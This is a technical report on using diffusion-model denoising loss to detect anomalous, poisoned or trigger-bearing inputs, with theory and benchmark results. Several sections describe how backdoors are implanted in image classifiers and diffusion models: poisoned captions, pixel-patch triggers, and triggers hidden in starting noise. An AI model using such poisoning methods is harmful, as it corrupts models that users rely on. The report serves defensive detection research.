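# Denoising loss in diffusion models as a signal for anomalous or trigger-bearing inputs

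## Denoising loss, conditioning prompts and triggers

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images or other data by removing noise, step by step, from a random starting point. During training, the network predicts the random noise that has been mixed into real examples, and the denoising loss is the error in that prediction. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a high loss on a new input may mean that the input is unlike that data, such as a photograph of the wrong kind of thing, a faulty sensor reading, or an image into which an attacker has put a hidden signal. How reliably the loss identifies such inputs depends a good deal on how one computes it.

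### Adding noise and measuring the error

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that much later work follows. Take a clean example x_0, say an image with its pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Draw noise ε of the same shape, with an independent value from the standard normal distribution for every pixel. Pick a timestep t between 1 and T, and mix the two:

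x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ᾱ_t is the share of signal variance that remains, which falls from almost 1 at the first timestep to almost 0 at the last. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 timesteps, and on their schedule ᾱ is about 0.90 at step 100, 0.08 at step 500 and 0.00004 at step 1,000. An image at step 100 is grainy but easy to recognise. At step 500 little more than its coarse layout remains, and at step 1,000 almost nothing does.

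The network, written ε_θ (θ stands for its weights), receives the noisy example x_t, the timestep t and usually a condition c, and returns its guess at the noise. The denoising loss is the average squared error of that guess:

L(x_0, c) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖²

The E stands for an average over random draws of ε and t, and the double bars for a sum of squares over all pixels. Many programs divide this sum by the number of pixels, which only changes the scale. With that division, a network that always predicted zero would have a loss of 1. Each training step picks an example and a timestep, draws noise, and adjusts θ to reduce the error. *Spatio-temporal Latent Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Reduced-order Modeling* (2026) gives the same loss formula for models of dynamical systems.

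With suitable weights on the timesteps, this error also bounds the likelihood the model assigns to an example, which is the main reason to hope it can expose unusual inputs. Ho and colleagues dropped those weights because the model generated better images without them.

A close relative of the denoising loss is the reconstruction error, the distance between an input and the copy that one gets by adding noise to it and removing it again. If the removal takes a single step, simple algebra connects the two: the squared noise error equals the squared reconstruction error multiplied by ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ). On Ho and colleagues' schedule that multiplier is about 8.7 at step 100 and 0.085 at step 500. The same visible mistake in the recovered image therefore weighs roughly a hundred times more in the loss at step 100 than at step 500, and a loss quoted without its noise levels means rather little. (Where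 the removal takes many steps the identity no longer holds, and the two scores can rank inputs differently.)

### The condition, and models that work on compressed images

The condition c is an input the model receives alongside the noisy example, such as a text prompt, a class label, another image, or a robot's observations. Each training example comes with its own condition, so the network learns to predict noise for an image given its caption. The loss therefore depends on both the image and the condition. A photograph of a dog should have a higher loss under "a photo of a garbage truck" than under "a photo of a dog", though this is not guaranteed. The prompt loss difference is the difference between the losses for the same example under two prompts.

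Many image diffusion models work on compressed images instead of pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an encoder, which compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent, and a decoder, which turns a latent back into an image. Their diffusion model adds noise to latents and predicts that noise. The loss formula is the same, except that the latent z_0 replaces x_0. Text or other conditions enter through concatenation with the noisy latent or through cross-attention, which lets the network's layers draw on an encoded form of the condition. Stable Diffusion, the widely used text-to-image model, is a latent diffusion model.

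Rombach and colleagues designed the encoder to compress images by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice. A faint hidden pattern could be such detail. If the encoder discards it, the pattern cannot raise the loss that a detector computes on the latent.

### Estimating the loss of one input

The average over all possible noise can't be computed exactly, so in practice one draws N pairs of a timestep and a noise sample, runs the network on each and averages the errors. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, had to work out how large N must be when they built a diffusion classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose prompt gives the lowest denoising loss. They took a picture of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, and computed the error under the prompts "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" (another large white dog). The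 error varied widely between noise samples, even for the same prompt. When they estimated each loss separately, thousands of samples were still too few to tell classes apart reliably.

The difference in loss between the two prompts varied much less. Li and colleagues therefore used the same timesteps and noise samples for every prompt, so that most of the random variation cancelled when they subtracted one prompt's loss from another's. For a dataset of pet breeds, they tried every class 25 times, kept the five with the lowest average error and tried each of those another 225 times, which took 18 seconds per image on a single graphics card. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, one image took about 1,000 seconds.

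They also tested single timesteps. Accuracy on the pets was highest near step 500, where the noise is moderate, though spreading the samples evenly over all timesteps did better as the number of samples grew. These findings concern the choice between prompts for one image. A detector that compares an image's loss with a fixed threshold has no second prompt's loss to subtract, so the variation between draws stays in its score unless it averages over enough of them.

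### Unusual inputs and tampered inputs

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training data, such as a chest X-ray given to a model trained on photographs of faces. "Anomaly" is a looser term. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use it in *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models* for instances that depart significantly from established normal patterns. A typical case is a scratched part on a production line in an otherwise normal picture. Because the scratch may cover only a few dozen pixels, a score averaged over the image can miss it while still catching the X-ray, which is unlike the training data throughout.

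A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker has altered or mislabelled to change what the model learns. An unaltered photograph of a dog is a poisoned sample if an attacker captions it "a photo of a garbage truck". A trigger-bearing input contains the pattern that sets off behaviour the attacker has implanted. One example is a stop sign with a particular sticker on it, shown to the model after training. Many poisoned samples also contain the trigger, because that is how the model learns to respond to it.

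A tampered image is not always anomalous. A trigger may be a tiny change to an otherwise ordinary picture. Poisoned samples in the training set are also part of the distribution the model learns, so an image that is out-of-distribution for a clean model may be in-distribution for a poisoned one.

### BadNets-style poisoning

The classic way to implant a trigger comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a paper on image classifiers. They copied some pictures of handwritten digits, brightened one pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner, gave the copies a wrong label and added them to the training data. The network learned to classify clean digits correctly and to give the wrong label when the corner was marked. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the single-pixel attack left the error on clean digits at most 0.17% above that of a network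 trained only on clean data, and it failed on at most 0.09% of the marked digits. In a second experiment, networks trained on traffic signs classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. Testing such a network on clean data does not reveal the trigger.

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied the method to diffusion models. They chose a target class, such as garbage trucks, added a trigger to images from the other classes and changed the captions of those images to "A photo of a garbage truck". One trigger was a black and white square a tenth of the size of the image. Another was a Hello Kitty picture laid over the whole photograph at a fifth of its strength. They then trained the model with the ordinary procedure and loss. Earlier attacks on diffusion models had also required the attacker to change the training procedure.

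Pan and colleagues define the poisoning ratio in their main text as a share of the entire training set, but their description of the attack treats it as a share of the images outside the target class. This report uses the second definition from here on. One of their datasets has 15 classes of 200 images each. At a ratio of 10%, the attacker poisons 280 of the 2,800 non-target images and moves them into a target class that has only 200 genuine images. Less than a tenth of the dataset is poisoned, but 58% of the images with the target caption carry the trigger, so a model trained on this set is likely to associate the trigger with the caption.

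### Where a trigger can sit

A BadNets-style attack puts the trigger in training images and, if the victim is a classifier, later in the image to be classified. With generative models, the trigger can also go elsewhere, most obviously in the text prompt, where the attacker trains the model to react to a chosen character or phrase. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of nine attacks, includes some that make the model draw a cat instead of the requested dog when the prompt contains the trigger, and others that add a patch or impose a painting style.

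The starting noise can also carry a trigger. In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) trained a model of celebrity faces that produces normal faces from normal noise, but a fixed picture of a cat when the noise contains a picture of eyeglasses. They changed the training so that, on poisoned examples, the network learned to predict the noise plus a multiple of an image containing the trigger. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) compares this attack with TrojDiff, which blends an entire picture into the noise instead of a small pattern.

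Finally, an image that steers the generation can hold the trigger, such as the damaged or blurred picture that a user submits for repair in Chou and colleagues' attack model. *Denoising Monte Carlo Renders with Diffusion Models* (2024) describes ControlNet, an extension that lets a user guide a latent diffusion model with edge maps, depth maps or outlines of objects. An attacker could also mark any of these condition images.

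### What the designer of a detector has to choose

A loss-based detector computes a denoising loss, or a difference between losses, and flags the input if the result crosses a threshold. The result depends on four choices.

The loss on a triggered image depends on which model scores it and on the condition that model is given. A clean model has not been trained on the trigger. Often, though, the defender has only the suspect dataset and trains the scoring model on it, which lowers the loss on the very samples the defender wants to find. The condition matters just as much, because changing it may reverse the result. Pan and colleagues report that their poisoned models had high losses around the trigger under a non-target class. A defender who does not know the attacker's target has to decide whether to score an image under its given caption, under every class in turn, or under no condition.

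The defender must also choose the noise levels. Strong noise hides small patterns, while weak noise makes the loss sensitive to fine texture that may be unrelated to an attack. The last choice is the threshold. A defender with trusted examples can set it at, for example, the 95th percentile of their losses, which keeps the false alarm rate at about 5% as long as new normal inputs resemble the trusted ones. Without trusted examples, the defender can discard the 10% of a dataset with the highest losses, but this removes 10% of the data even when the dataset is clean.

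### Measures of success

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that anomalous inputs tend to score lower than normal ones.

The other detection measures require a threshold. Recall is the share of anomalous inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal inputs that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are anomalous, and it depends heavily on how rare the anomalies are. Suppose 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned and a filter has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 5%. It flags 450 poisoned images and 2,475 clean ones, so its precision is about 15%.

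The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. For a classifier, this is the share of triggered images that land in the target class. For a generator, the output images must be judged, and Lin and colleagues used an image classifier or GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to do this. A defence can lower the ASR without identifying any poisoned images, so a low ASR does not prove good detection.

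### Inputs that have no denoising loss

Computing the denoising loss means adding known noise to a clean example x_0. A training image can serve as x_0, with its caption as the condition, and so can an image to be classified. For these inputs, one can ask directly whether a high loss reliably marks a trigger, a poisoned label or a foreign image.

A text prompt alone has no denoising loss because there is no image to add noise to. An image generated from the prompt can be scored, but only after the backdoor has affected it, and a poisoned model may well assign a low loss to its own output. Starting noise has a similar problem because there is no clean image under it to check a prediction against. The model does not denoise a condition image, so scoring one requires either the picture that belongs with it or a separate diffusion model trained on condition images. A detector that has to catch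 a trigger in a prompt or in the starting noise before the picture is finished must therefore measure something else.

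## Theory: what a high or low loss says about an input

Even a perfect denoiser has a loss above zero, because a noisy image x_t could have come from many different clean images, each paired with a different noise pattern, and x_t isn't enough to determine which pair produced it. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error, written ε*, is the average of all the possible noise patterns, each weighted by its probability given x_t and the condition c.

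### How much of the loss a better model could remove

Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion*, split a network's error into the part that the ideal guess would share and the part that the network adds. For noise prediction at a fixed noise level, the split is

E‖ε − ε_θ‖² = E‖ε − ε*‖² + E‖ε* − ε_θ‖²

The averages are over both the data and the noise. The first term on the right is irreducible because it comes from noise that no model could predict from x_t. The second term is the network's error, which more training or a larger network can reduce. The cross term is zero because ε − ε* averages to zero at every x_t.

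The sizes of the two terms vary a lot between models. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains diffusion models on a language model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. It fits the curve L = 0.52 + 435.1·C^−0.169 to the training loss, where C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, and takes 0.52 as the irreducible part. (The networks predict the noise minus the clean example, so these losses are on a different scale from those of plain noise prediction.) On this curve, a model trained with 10^17 operations has a loss of about 1.10, and more than half of that is the model's own error. With 10^19 operations, the loss is about 0.79, and a third of it is the model's error. A loss of 0.95 would be low for the smaller training run but high for the larger one, so a threshold set on one model can't be reused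 for another.

A high loss on a single image can therefore have several causes, and the loss alone is not enough to tell them apart. Images of gravel and foliage tend to have high losses under any model because their fine texture is hard to distinguish from noise. An image unlike the training data can have a high loss because the ideal guess is weighted towards clean images that are probable given the training data, and the actual clean image is not one of them. An undertrained network has high losses on nearly all images.

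The split holds on average over the data, but the cross term need not vanish for a single image, so a network can have a lower loss on that image than the ideal denoiser, for example when it has memorised the image. If the training set is treated as the whole distribution, the ideal denoiser returns a weighted average of the training images, with most of the weight on those closest to the noisy input. At low noise, the closest is nearly always the image to which the noise was added, so the loss on every training image, clean or poisoned, approaches zero. A scoring model trained for too long on the suspect dataset may come close to this.

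### A case with an exact answer

Suppose that every pixel value in the data follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, independently of the other pixels. The ideal guess is then a simple linear function of the noisy pixel:

ε* = √(1 − ᾱ) · (x_t − √ᾱ · μ)

Substituting the recipe for x_t gives the error ε − ε* = ᾱ·ε − √(ᾱ(1 − ᾱ))·(x_0 − μ). Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives the expected loss per pixel:

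ᾱ² + ᾱ(1 − ᾱ)(x_0 − μ)²

The first term is the same for every image, and the second grows with the pixel's squared distance from the mean. That squared distance averages 1 over the dataset, so the average loss is ᾱ.

Now let ᾱ = 0.5 and μ = 0, so that a pixel value of 0 is mid-grey. The average loss is 0.5. A pixel at x_0 = 3, three standard deviations from the mean, has a loss of 2.5, and a detector that flags high losses would easily catch an image full of such pixels. But a pixel at 0 has a loss of only 0.25, so a uniform mid-grey image has half the loss of an ordinary image, even though the data contain nothing like it.

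A 32 × 32 image with three colour channels has 3,072 values. The high and low losses on these values largely balance out, so nearly all ordinary images have losses between 0.48 and 0.52. The standard deviation is about 0.0064, so the grey image, which has the lowest possible expected loss, is 39 standard deviations below the average.

Real pixels are neither independent nor normally distributed, so these numbers do not apply to photographs, but the mechanism does. Simple images are easy to denoise whether or not they resemble the training data. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) reports that a trained network's loss at low noise can be lower on simple images unlike its training data than on more complex images that resemble it.

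### From loss to likelihood

The likelihood p(x|c) is the probability density that the model assigns to image x under condition c. Unusual images should have a low density and therefore a high −log p(x|c).

Ho and colleagues derived the bound that links this quantity to the loss by treating generation as a chain of small denoising steps. For each step, they compared the distribution the model uses with the one that would be correct if the clean image were known. The sum of these mismatches, plus a term for each end of the chain, can never be smaller than −log p(x_0). Since every step adds or removes Gaussian noise, each mismatch reduces to the squared noise error multiplied by a weight:

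β_t² / (2σ_t² α_t (1 − ᾱ_t))

Here β_t is the variance of the noise added at step t, α_t is 1 − β_t, and σ_t² is the variance of the model's own denoising step. Ho and colleagues set σ_t² equal to β_t in some of their experiments. With that choice and their noise schedule, the weight is about 0.27 at step 2, 0.010 at step 100 and 0.0055 at step 500, so an error at step 2 counts about fifty times as much as an equal error at step 500.

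The weights look less arbitrary if one measures noise by the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, λ = log(ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ)). Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, give the bound in this form. With the condition added, which changes nothing in the derivation, it reads:

−log p(x|c) ≤ ½ ∫ E‖ε − ε_θ(x_λ, c, λ)‖² dλ + constant

Here x_λ is the noisy image at level λ, and every λ has the same weight. The constant does not depend on the network, and it hardly depends on the image if the integral covers a wide enough range of noise.

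For an ideal denoiser, Kong and colleagues replace the inequality with an equation. Let ℓ(x, λ) be the ideal denoiser's loss on image x at noise level λ, and let d be the number of pixel values. Written in terms of noise errors, their result is

−log p(x) = (d/2) log(2πe) − ½ ∫ (ᾱ·d − ℓ(x, λ)) dλ

The term ᾱ·d is the average loss on Gaussian data from the worked example, so the formula compares how hard x is to denoise with how hard Gaussian data is to denoise, and sums the comparison over all noise levels. The formula gives the correct result for the Gaussian pixel with mean 0. The bracket becomes ᾱ(1 − ᾱ)(1 − x²), its integral over λ is 1 − x², and the result is ½ log(2π) + ½x², which is exactly −log p(x) for a standard normal distribution.

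The same calculation shows that correct weights do not solve the grey-image problem. The grey image's −log p is about ½ lower per pixel value than an ordinary image's, or about 1,536 lower for 3,072 values. A perfect model would therefore give the grey image a density about e^1,536 times that of an image from the dataset.

### Why the training loss is not a likelihood

Most diffusion models train on the unweighted loss, which averages the error evenly over timesteps. Kingma and Gao show that this is the same integral over λ with a weight that depends on the noise level. On the cosine schedule, a common alternative to Ho and colleagues' schedule, the weight is proportional to 2√(ᾱ(1 − ᾱ)). This expression equals 1 where half of the signal variance remains, 0.6 where 90% remains and about 0.2 where 99% remains.

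Such weights can reverse the ranking of two images. Suppose image A's loss per pixel is 0.1 higher than image B's at low noise levels, where 99% to 99.99% of the signal variance remains, and 0.1 lower at middle noise levels, where 27% to 73% remains. Their losses are equal elsewhere. The low-noise range is more than twice as wide as the middle range on the λ scale, so A is the less likely image under the likelihood bound. The unweighted loss gives the middle range about five times as much influence as the low-noise range, so B gets the higher unweighted loss.

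Ho and colleagues trained one model of small photographs on the true bound and another on the unweighted loss. The first needed at most 3.70 bits per pixel value to encode a test image losslessly, against 3.75 for the second. But the second produced far better pictures, with a Fréchet inception distance (a measure of how far generated images are from real ones) of 3.17 instead of 13.51. Ho and colleagues also found that most of the bits encoded details that people cannot see. A detector that uses the true bound's weights will therefore be sensitive mainly to such details, which may help it detect a faint trigger but makes it poor at detecting that a picture shows the wrong kind of thing.

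Some training losses lie between these two. Kingma and Gao prove that if the weight never falls as the noise grows, the loss is a likelihood bound for noisy copies of the data, averaged over a range of noise levels. Fine detail counts for less in such copies. On the cosine schedule, the condition holds for one widely used loss, where the network predicts a mixture of noise and clean image. It fails for plain noise prediction because the weight starts to fall once most of the signal is gone.

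### Typical inputs and thresholds on both sides

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) uses the typical set to explain why the most probable image almost never occurs. The typical set contains the inputs whose −log p is close to its average, which is the entropy of the distribution. For d independent normal pixels with variance 1, this set is a thin shell at a distance of √d from the mean, which is about 55 for 3,072 values. The grey image is at the centre of the shell, where the density is highest, but the region around the centre has so little volume compared with the shell that practically no sample lands there.

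A detector that flags only high losses assumes that anomalies are harder to denoise than normal inputs. This is plausible for a noisy sensor or a cluttered scene, but it is wrong for a camera with the lens cap on and may be wrong for a trigger that covers part of a textured photograph with a flat patch.

The test that Nalisnick and colleagues propose flags deviations in both directions. For a batch of M inputs, they compute the average of −log p, subtract the entropy and take the absolute value:

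|average of −log p(x) over the batch − entropy|

They estimate the entropy from the average over the training set. They then draw many random batches of size M from normal examples that the model has not trained on, compute the same quantity for each batch, and use a high percentile of the results (the 99th in their experiments) as the threshold. With M = 1 the test applies to single inputs. One can run the same procedure with a denoising loss in place of −log p and the mean loss on trusted images in place of the entropy. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) reports that on images of a single flat colour, this test had an AUROC of 1.0 with a diffusion model's likelihood bound, against 0.0 for the plain likelihood under two older kinds of generative model.

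Flagging both high and low losses makes a detector less sensitive to high ones if the false positive rate stays the same. To keep that rate at 5%, a detector with two thresholds might flag the highest 2.5% and the lowest 2.5% of losses on normal inputs instead of the highest 5%. If these losses follow a Gaussian distribution, the upper threshold rises from 1.64 to 1.96 standard deviations above the mean, and the detector misses anomalies with losses between those two values.

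Some anomalous inputs also have an ordinary loss. In the Gaussian example, an image with every pixel at 1 has an expected loss of 0.5, the same as the average over the data. It lies in the shell, at distance √d from the mean, and passes the test even though the model would never generate a uniform light-grey picture. More generally, Nalisnick and colleagues note that their test cannot reliably detect a foreign distribution whose typical set lies inside the model's. Models of varied data are more exposed to this because they have large typical sets. Averaging over a larger batch does not help, because every member of the batch looks ordinary.

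### Comparing two prompts

Much of an image's loss is unrelated to what the image shows. The texture of a lawn, for example, is about as hard to predict under "a photo of a dog" as under "a photo of a garbage truck", so subtracting one loss from the other removes most of the texture's contribution. This prompt loss difference keeps the part of the loss that depends on the prompt.

A two-pixel example shows how the cancellation works in the Gaussian formula. Suppose the first pixel has mean 1 under prompt A and −1 under prompt B, and the second pixel has mean 0 under both. At ᾱ = 0.5, the image (1, 0) has a total loss of 0.5 under A and 1.5 under B, so the loss is 1 higher under B. Changing the second pixel from 0 to 3 makes the image far more unusual, but it raises both losses by 2.25, to 2.75 and 3.75, so the difference is still 1.

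The prompt loss difference usefully ignores how complex an image is, but it also misses any anomaly that is equally unlikely under both prompts. A chest X-ray may have a very high loss under both the "dog" and "garbage truck" prompts, with almost no difference between them. For a mislabelled photograph of a dog, the difference should be large under a clean model.

With equal weights on the λ scale, half the integral of the difference estimates a log-likelihood ratio:

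½ ∫ [loss under B − loss under A] dλ ≈ log p(x|A) − log p(x|B)

For an ideal denoiser this is exact, because the Gaussian reference terms in Kong and colleagues' equation are the same under both prompts and cancel. For a real network it is only an estimate. Each integral gives an upper bound on −log p, but the difference between two upper bounds does not bound the difference in −log p. If few training images had caption B and the network predicts noise badly under it, the estimate will be biased toward A for reasons unrelated to the image.

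One can also compare a prompt with no prompt. By Bayes' rule, log p(x|c) − log p(x) equals log p(c|x) − log p(c), so the difference measures how much more probable the caption becomes given the image. *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (2026) averages this comparison over a dataset. It defines the information a feature carries at a given noise level in terms of the gap between the lowest achievable errors without and with the feature. This gap should appear at strong noise for a caption that fixes a picture's overall layout, and at weak noise for one that specifies only a surface texture.

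*Diffusion Models as Data Mining Tools* (Siglidis, Holynski and colleagues, 2024) compares the loss with and without an image's label to find the parts of the image that are characteristic of that label. It defines the visual typicality of each region as the loss without the label minus the loss with it. A region is typical in this sense if the label helps the model denoise it, however common or rare the region is in the data. This has little to do with Nalisnick and colleagues' typical set.

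In one experiment, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 344,224 street-view pictures labelled by country. The labelled prompts took the form "A Google streetview image of France", and the unlabelled prompt was "A Google streetview image". They averaged the score over small patches, kept the highest-scoring patches and grouped similar ones together. The groups included post boxes and garbage cans for the United States and bollards for Thailand. The method also picked out marks left by street-view image processing, and traces of printing and scanning in a collection of old portraits and cars. These artefacts were unwanted for their purpose, but a trigger is also an artefact that occurs with a label, so the same score might help find one in a poisoned dataset.

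Siglidis and colleagues tested how precisely these typicality maps locate disease in chest X-rays. They fine-tuned the model on 108,948 X-rays with disease labels, then compared its maps with boxes that experts had drawn around the diseased areas in 879 test images. Fine-tuning raised the area under the precision–recall curve, which would be 100% for a perfect map, from 3.2% to 9.6% overall and from 2% to 16.6% for lung masses. The maps remained crude, but the model had learned something about location from labels that did not include it. The very low score before fine-tuning also shows how much the result depends on the model having learned what the labels mean.

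### Which noise levels reveal what

In the Gaussian example, the factor ᾱ(1 − ᾱ) determines how strongly the loss depends on a pixel's content. It peaks at 0.25 when half of the signal variance remains and drops to about 0.01 when 99% or 1% remains. With very little noise, x_t is close to the clean value, and the remaining error depends mostly on the noise. When the noise is very strong, the model can estimate it almost directly from x_t, whatever the image was.

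Real images contain patterns of very different strengths, and each affects the loss most at its own noise level. Kong and colleagues extend the Gaussian calculation to correlated pixels by treating each independent pattern of variation separately, such as overall brightness or a fine checkerboard. The loss is most sensitive to a pattern when the signal-to-noise ratio ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ) equals one divided by the pattern's variance. A broad pattern with a variance of 100 has its greatest effect where about 1% of the signal variance remains, and a faint one with a variance of 0.01 where about 99% remains. In photographs, broad patterns vary far more than fine ones. A detector for the wrong kind of object should therefore use fairly strong noise, while one for a faint pixel pattern needs weak noise.

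Averaging over all noise levels is a compromise that can bury either effect. Siglidis and colleagues got better results when they left out the weakest 10% and the strongest 30% of the noise range, because the extremes added patches that scored highly without being informative. Goodier and Campbell instead combine noise levels, subtracting the loss over the whole range from the loss at low noise so that the influence of image complexity partly cancels. (They use absolute errors and weights of their own, so neither loss is a likelihood bound in the strict sense, although they describe them that way.)

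### How many noise samples a score needs

For the 3,072-value Gaussian images at ᾱ = 0.5, the loss of one ordinary image varies between noise draws with a standard deviation of about 0.011. The expected loss varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.0064. An anomaly that raises the loss by 0.02 would be three standard deviations above the ordinary mean with the loss averaged over many draws, but only about one and a half with a single draw.

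Random timesteps add much more variation. The average loss in the Gaussian case is ᾱ, which on Ho and colleagues' schedule is about eleven times as high at step 100 as at step 500. If one image gets more early timesteps than another, its score will be higher whatever it shows. The simplest remedy is to use the same fixed set of timesteps for every input, as Goodier and Campbell do with 100 evenly spaced ones. Kingma and Gao show that, between fixed endpoints, the noise schedule does not change the expected value of a weighted loss, but does change how much an estimate of it varies. Drawing more samples from the noise levels that contribute most to the weighted loss makes the estimate vary less, if one adjusts the weights to match.

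For the prompt loss difference, sharing the noise between prompts matters even more. Suppose two prompts imply different means, 2 apart, for only 10 of the 3,072 values. At ᾱ = 0.5, the expected difference in total loss is about 10 for an image that fits one of the prompts. With separate noise for each prompt, a single estimate of that difference has a standard deviation of about 48, because it includes random variation from all the other values twice. With the same noise for both prompts, that variation cancels exactly and the standard deviation falls to about 3. Separate noise would therefore require more than 200 times as many samples to reach the same precision. This is consistent with what Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues saw when they tried to distinguish a Great Pyrenees from a Samoyed.

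## Benchmark tests on out-of-distribution images

In theory, the loss on an out-of-distribution image can be higher than, lower than or equal to the loss on the training data. To find out which happens with real images, researchers train a diffusion model on one dataset, such as photographs of celebrities, and use it to score two groups of images. The first group comes from the same dataset but was held out of training, and the second comes from another dataset, such as pictures of house numbers. The AUROC measures how well the score separates the two groups. The first group has to be held out because the loss can be lower on images the model trained on, which would make any new image look out-of-distribution.

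Most of these tests use images of 32 × 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and CIFAR-100 contains photographs of a hundred kinds of things. SVHN contains house numbers cropped from street photographs, and CelebA contains photographs of faces. Two datasets are greyscale: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains items of clothing. Below, "CIFAR-10 against SVHN" means that the model was trained on CIFAR-10 and the out-of-distribution images came from SVHN.

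### Foreign images with lower losses

In 2018 Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues reported, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, that generative models can assign a higher likelihood to images from another dataset than to images from their own. They tested older kinds of models, but Goodier and Campbell found the same pattern in diffusion models. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the average loss was lower on house numbers than on new CIFAR-10 photographs at all noise levels. For a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, handwritten digits had a lower average loss than new Fashion-MNIST images at weak noise but a higher one at strong noise. When they swapped the datasets in each pair and trained on the simpler images, the images from the other dataset had the higher average loss in both cases.

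Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) report AUROCs for this effect in *DUO*. One of their scores is the squared error of a one-step reconstruction at five weak noise levels, each of which keeps more than three quarters of the signal variance. They standardized the errors at each level using the mean and standard deviation on normal images. This removes the constant factor between this error and the denoising loss, so the score is effectively the loss. With SVHN as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, the AUROC was 0.993. With the roles reversed, it was 0.148, so the house number had the lower loss in about 85% of comparisons. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and SVHN as the anomalies, it was 0.122.

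They also measured what causes the reversal. At a fixed noise level, the gap in average reconstruction error splits into two parts:

E_foreign − E_own = (B_foreign − B_own) + M

Here E is the average error of the model under test on each dataset, and B is the lowest average error that any model could reach on that dataset. M is the average squared distance between the outputs of the ideal models for the two datasets when both receive noisy foreign images. M is never negative, and it is the only term that depends on the images being foreign to the model. The difference between the two B terms depends only on how much easier one dataset is to denoise than the other.

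To estimate these quantities, Javid and colleagues compared the CIFAR models with a model trained on SVHN. The house numbers were so much easier to denoise that M offset only 18% to 51% of their advantage. The estimated parts added up to the observed gap with an error of at most 8.3%. The CIFAR models therefore had a higher loss on house numbers than the SVHN model had, but a lower loss than they had on CIFAR photographs.

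A detector that flags low losses would do well on these two pairs, with AUROCs of 0.852 and 0.878, but would fail on SVHN against CIFAR-10. Choosing in advance whether to flag low or high losses requires knowing what the out-of-distribution images will look like. A detector with thresholds on both sides avoids this choice but is somewhat less sensitive in each direction than a one-sided detector.

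### Loss and reconstruction on satellite images

Several early detectors scored an image by how well the model could restore it, rather than by the loss. Le Bellier and Audebert (2024), in *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, compared the two approaches on satellite photographs of Germany and East Louisiana. They trained one unconditional model per region on 256 × 256 images taken before a flood. They then tested whether each score could separate images taken before the flood from those taken after, images with flooded roads or buildings from images without, and images of one region from images of the other.

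The raw loss score adds noise at several levels up to a chosen maximum and averages the weighted errors. The one-step score uses a single noise level and averages over several noise samples. The third score, ODEED, adds no random noise. It uses a differential equation, defined by the diffusion model, that gives a deterministic path between an image and a noisy version of it. ODEED moves the image along this path to a chosen noise level and back, usually in 20 steps each way, and measures how far the result is from the original. With a perfect model and exact calculation, the image would return unchanged.

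For the one-step score and ODEED, they measured the distance between original and copy in two ways. One is the squared difference between pixels. The other is LPIPS, which compares the features that a trained image-recognition network extracts from each picture and agrees better with human judgements of similarity. The AUROCs were as follows, with the raw loss weighted as in training:

| Test | Raw loss | One-step, pixels | One-step, LPIPS | ODEED, pixels | ODEED, LPIPS |
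|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before/after flood, Germany | 0.504 | 0.288 | 0.745 | 0.656 | 0.879 |
| Before/after flood, Louisiana | 0.523 | 0.422 | 0.909 | 0.690 | 0.945 |
| Visible flooding, Germany | 0.597 | 0.685 | 0.605 | 0.836 | 0.753 |
| Visible flooding, Louisiana | 0.710 | 0.734 | 0.768 | 0.869 | 0.641 |
| Other region, model of Germany | 0.670 | 0.863 | 0.796 | 0.412 | 0.543 |
| Other region, model of Louisiana | 0.559 | 0.335 | 0.821 | 0.609 | 0.683 |

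The raw loss was close to chance at distinguishing images taken before a flood from those taken after. A second set of weights, which emphasized strong noise, raised the scores to 0.700 and 0.757 for visible flooding, but lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.604 when the Germany model was used to detect images of Louisiana. Le Bellier and Audebert suggest that averaging over a wide range of noise levels hides the differences.

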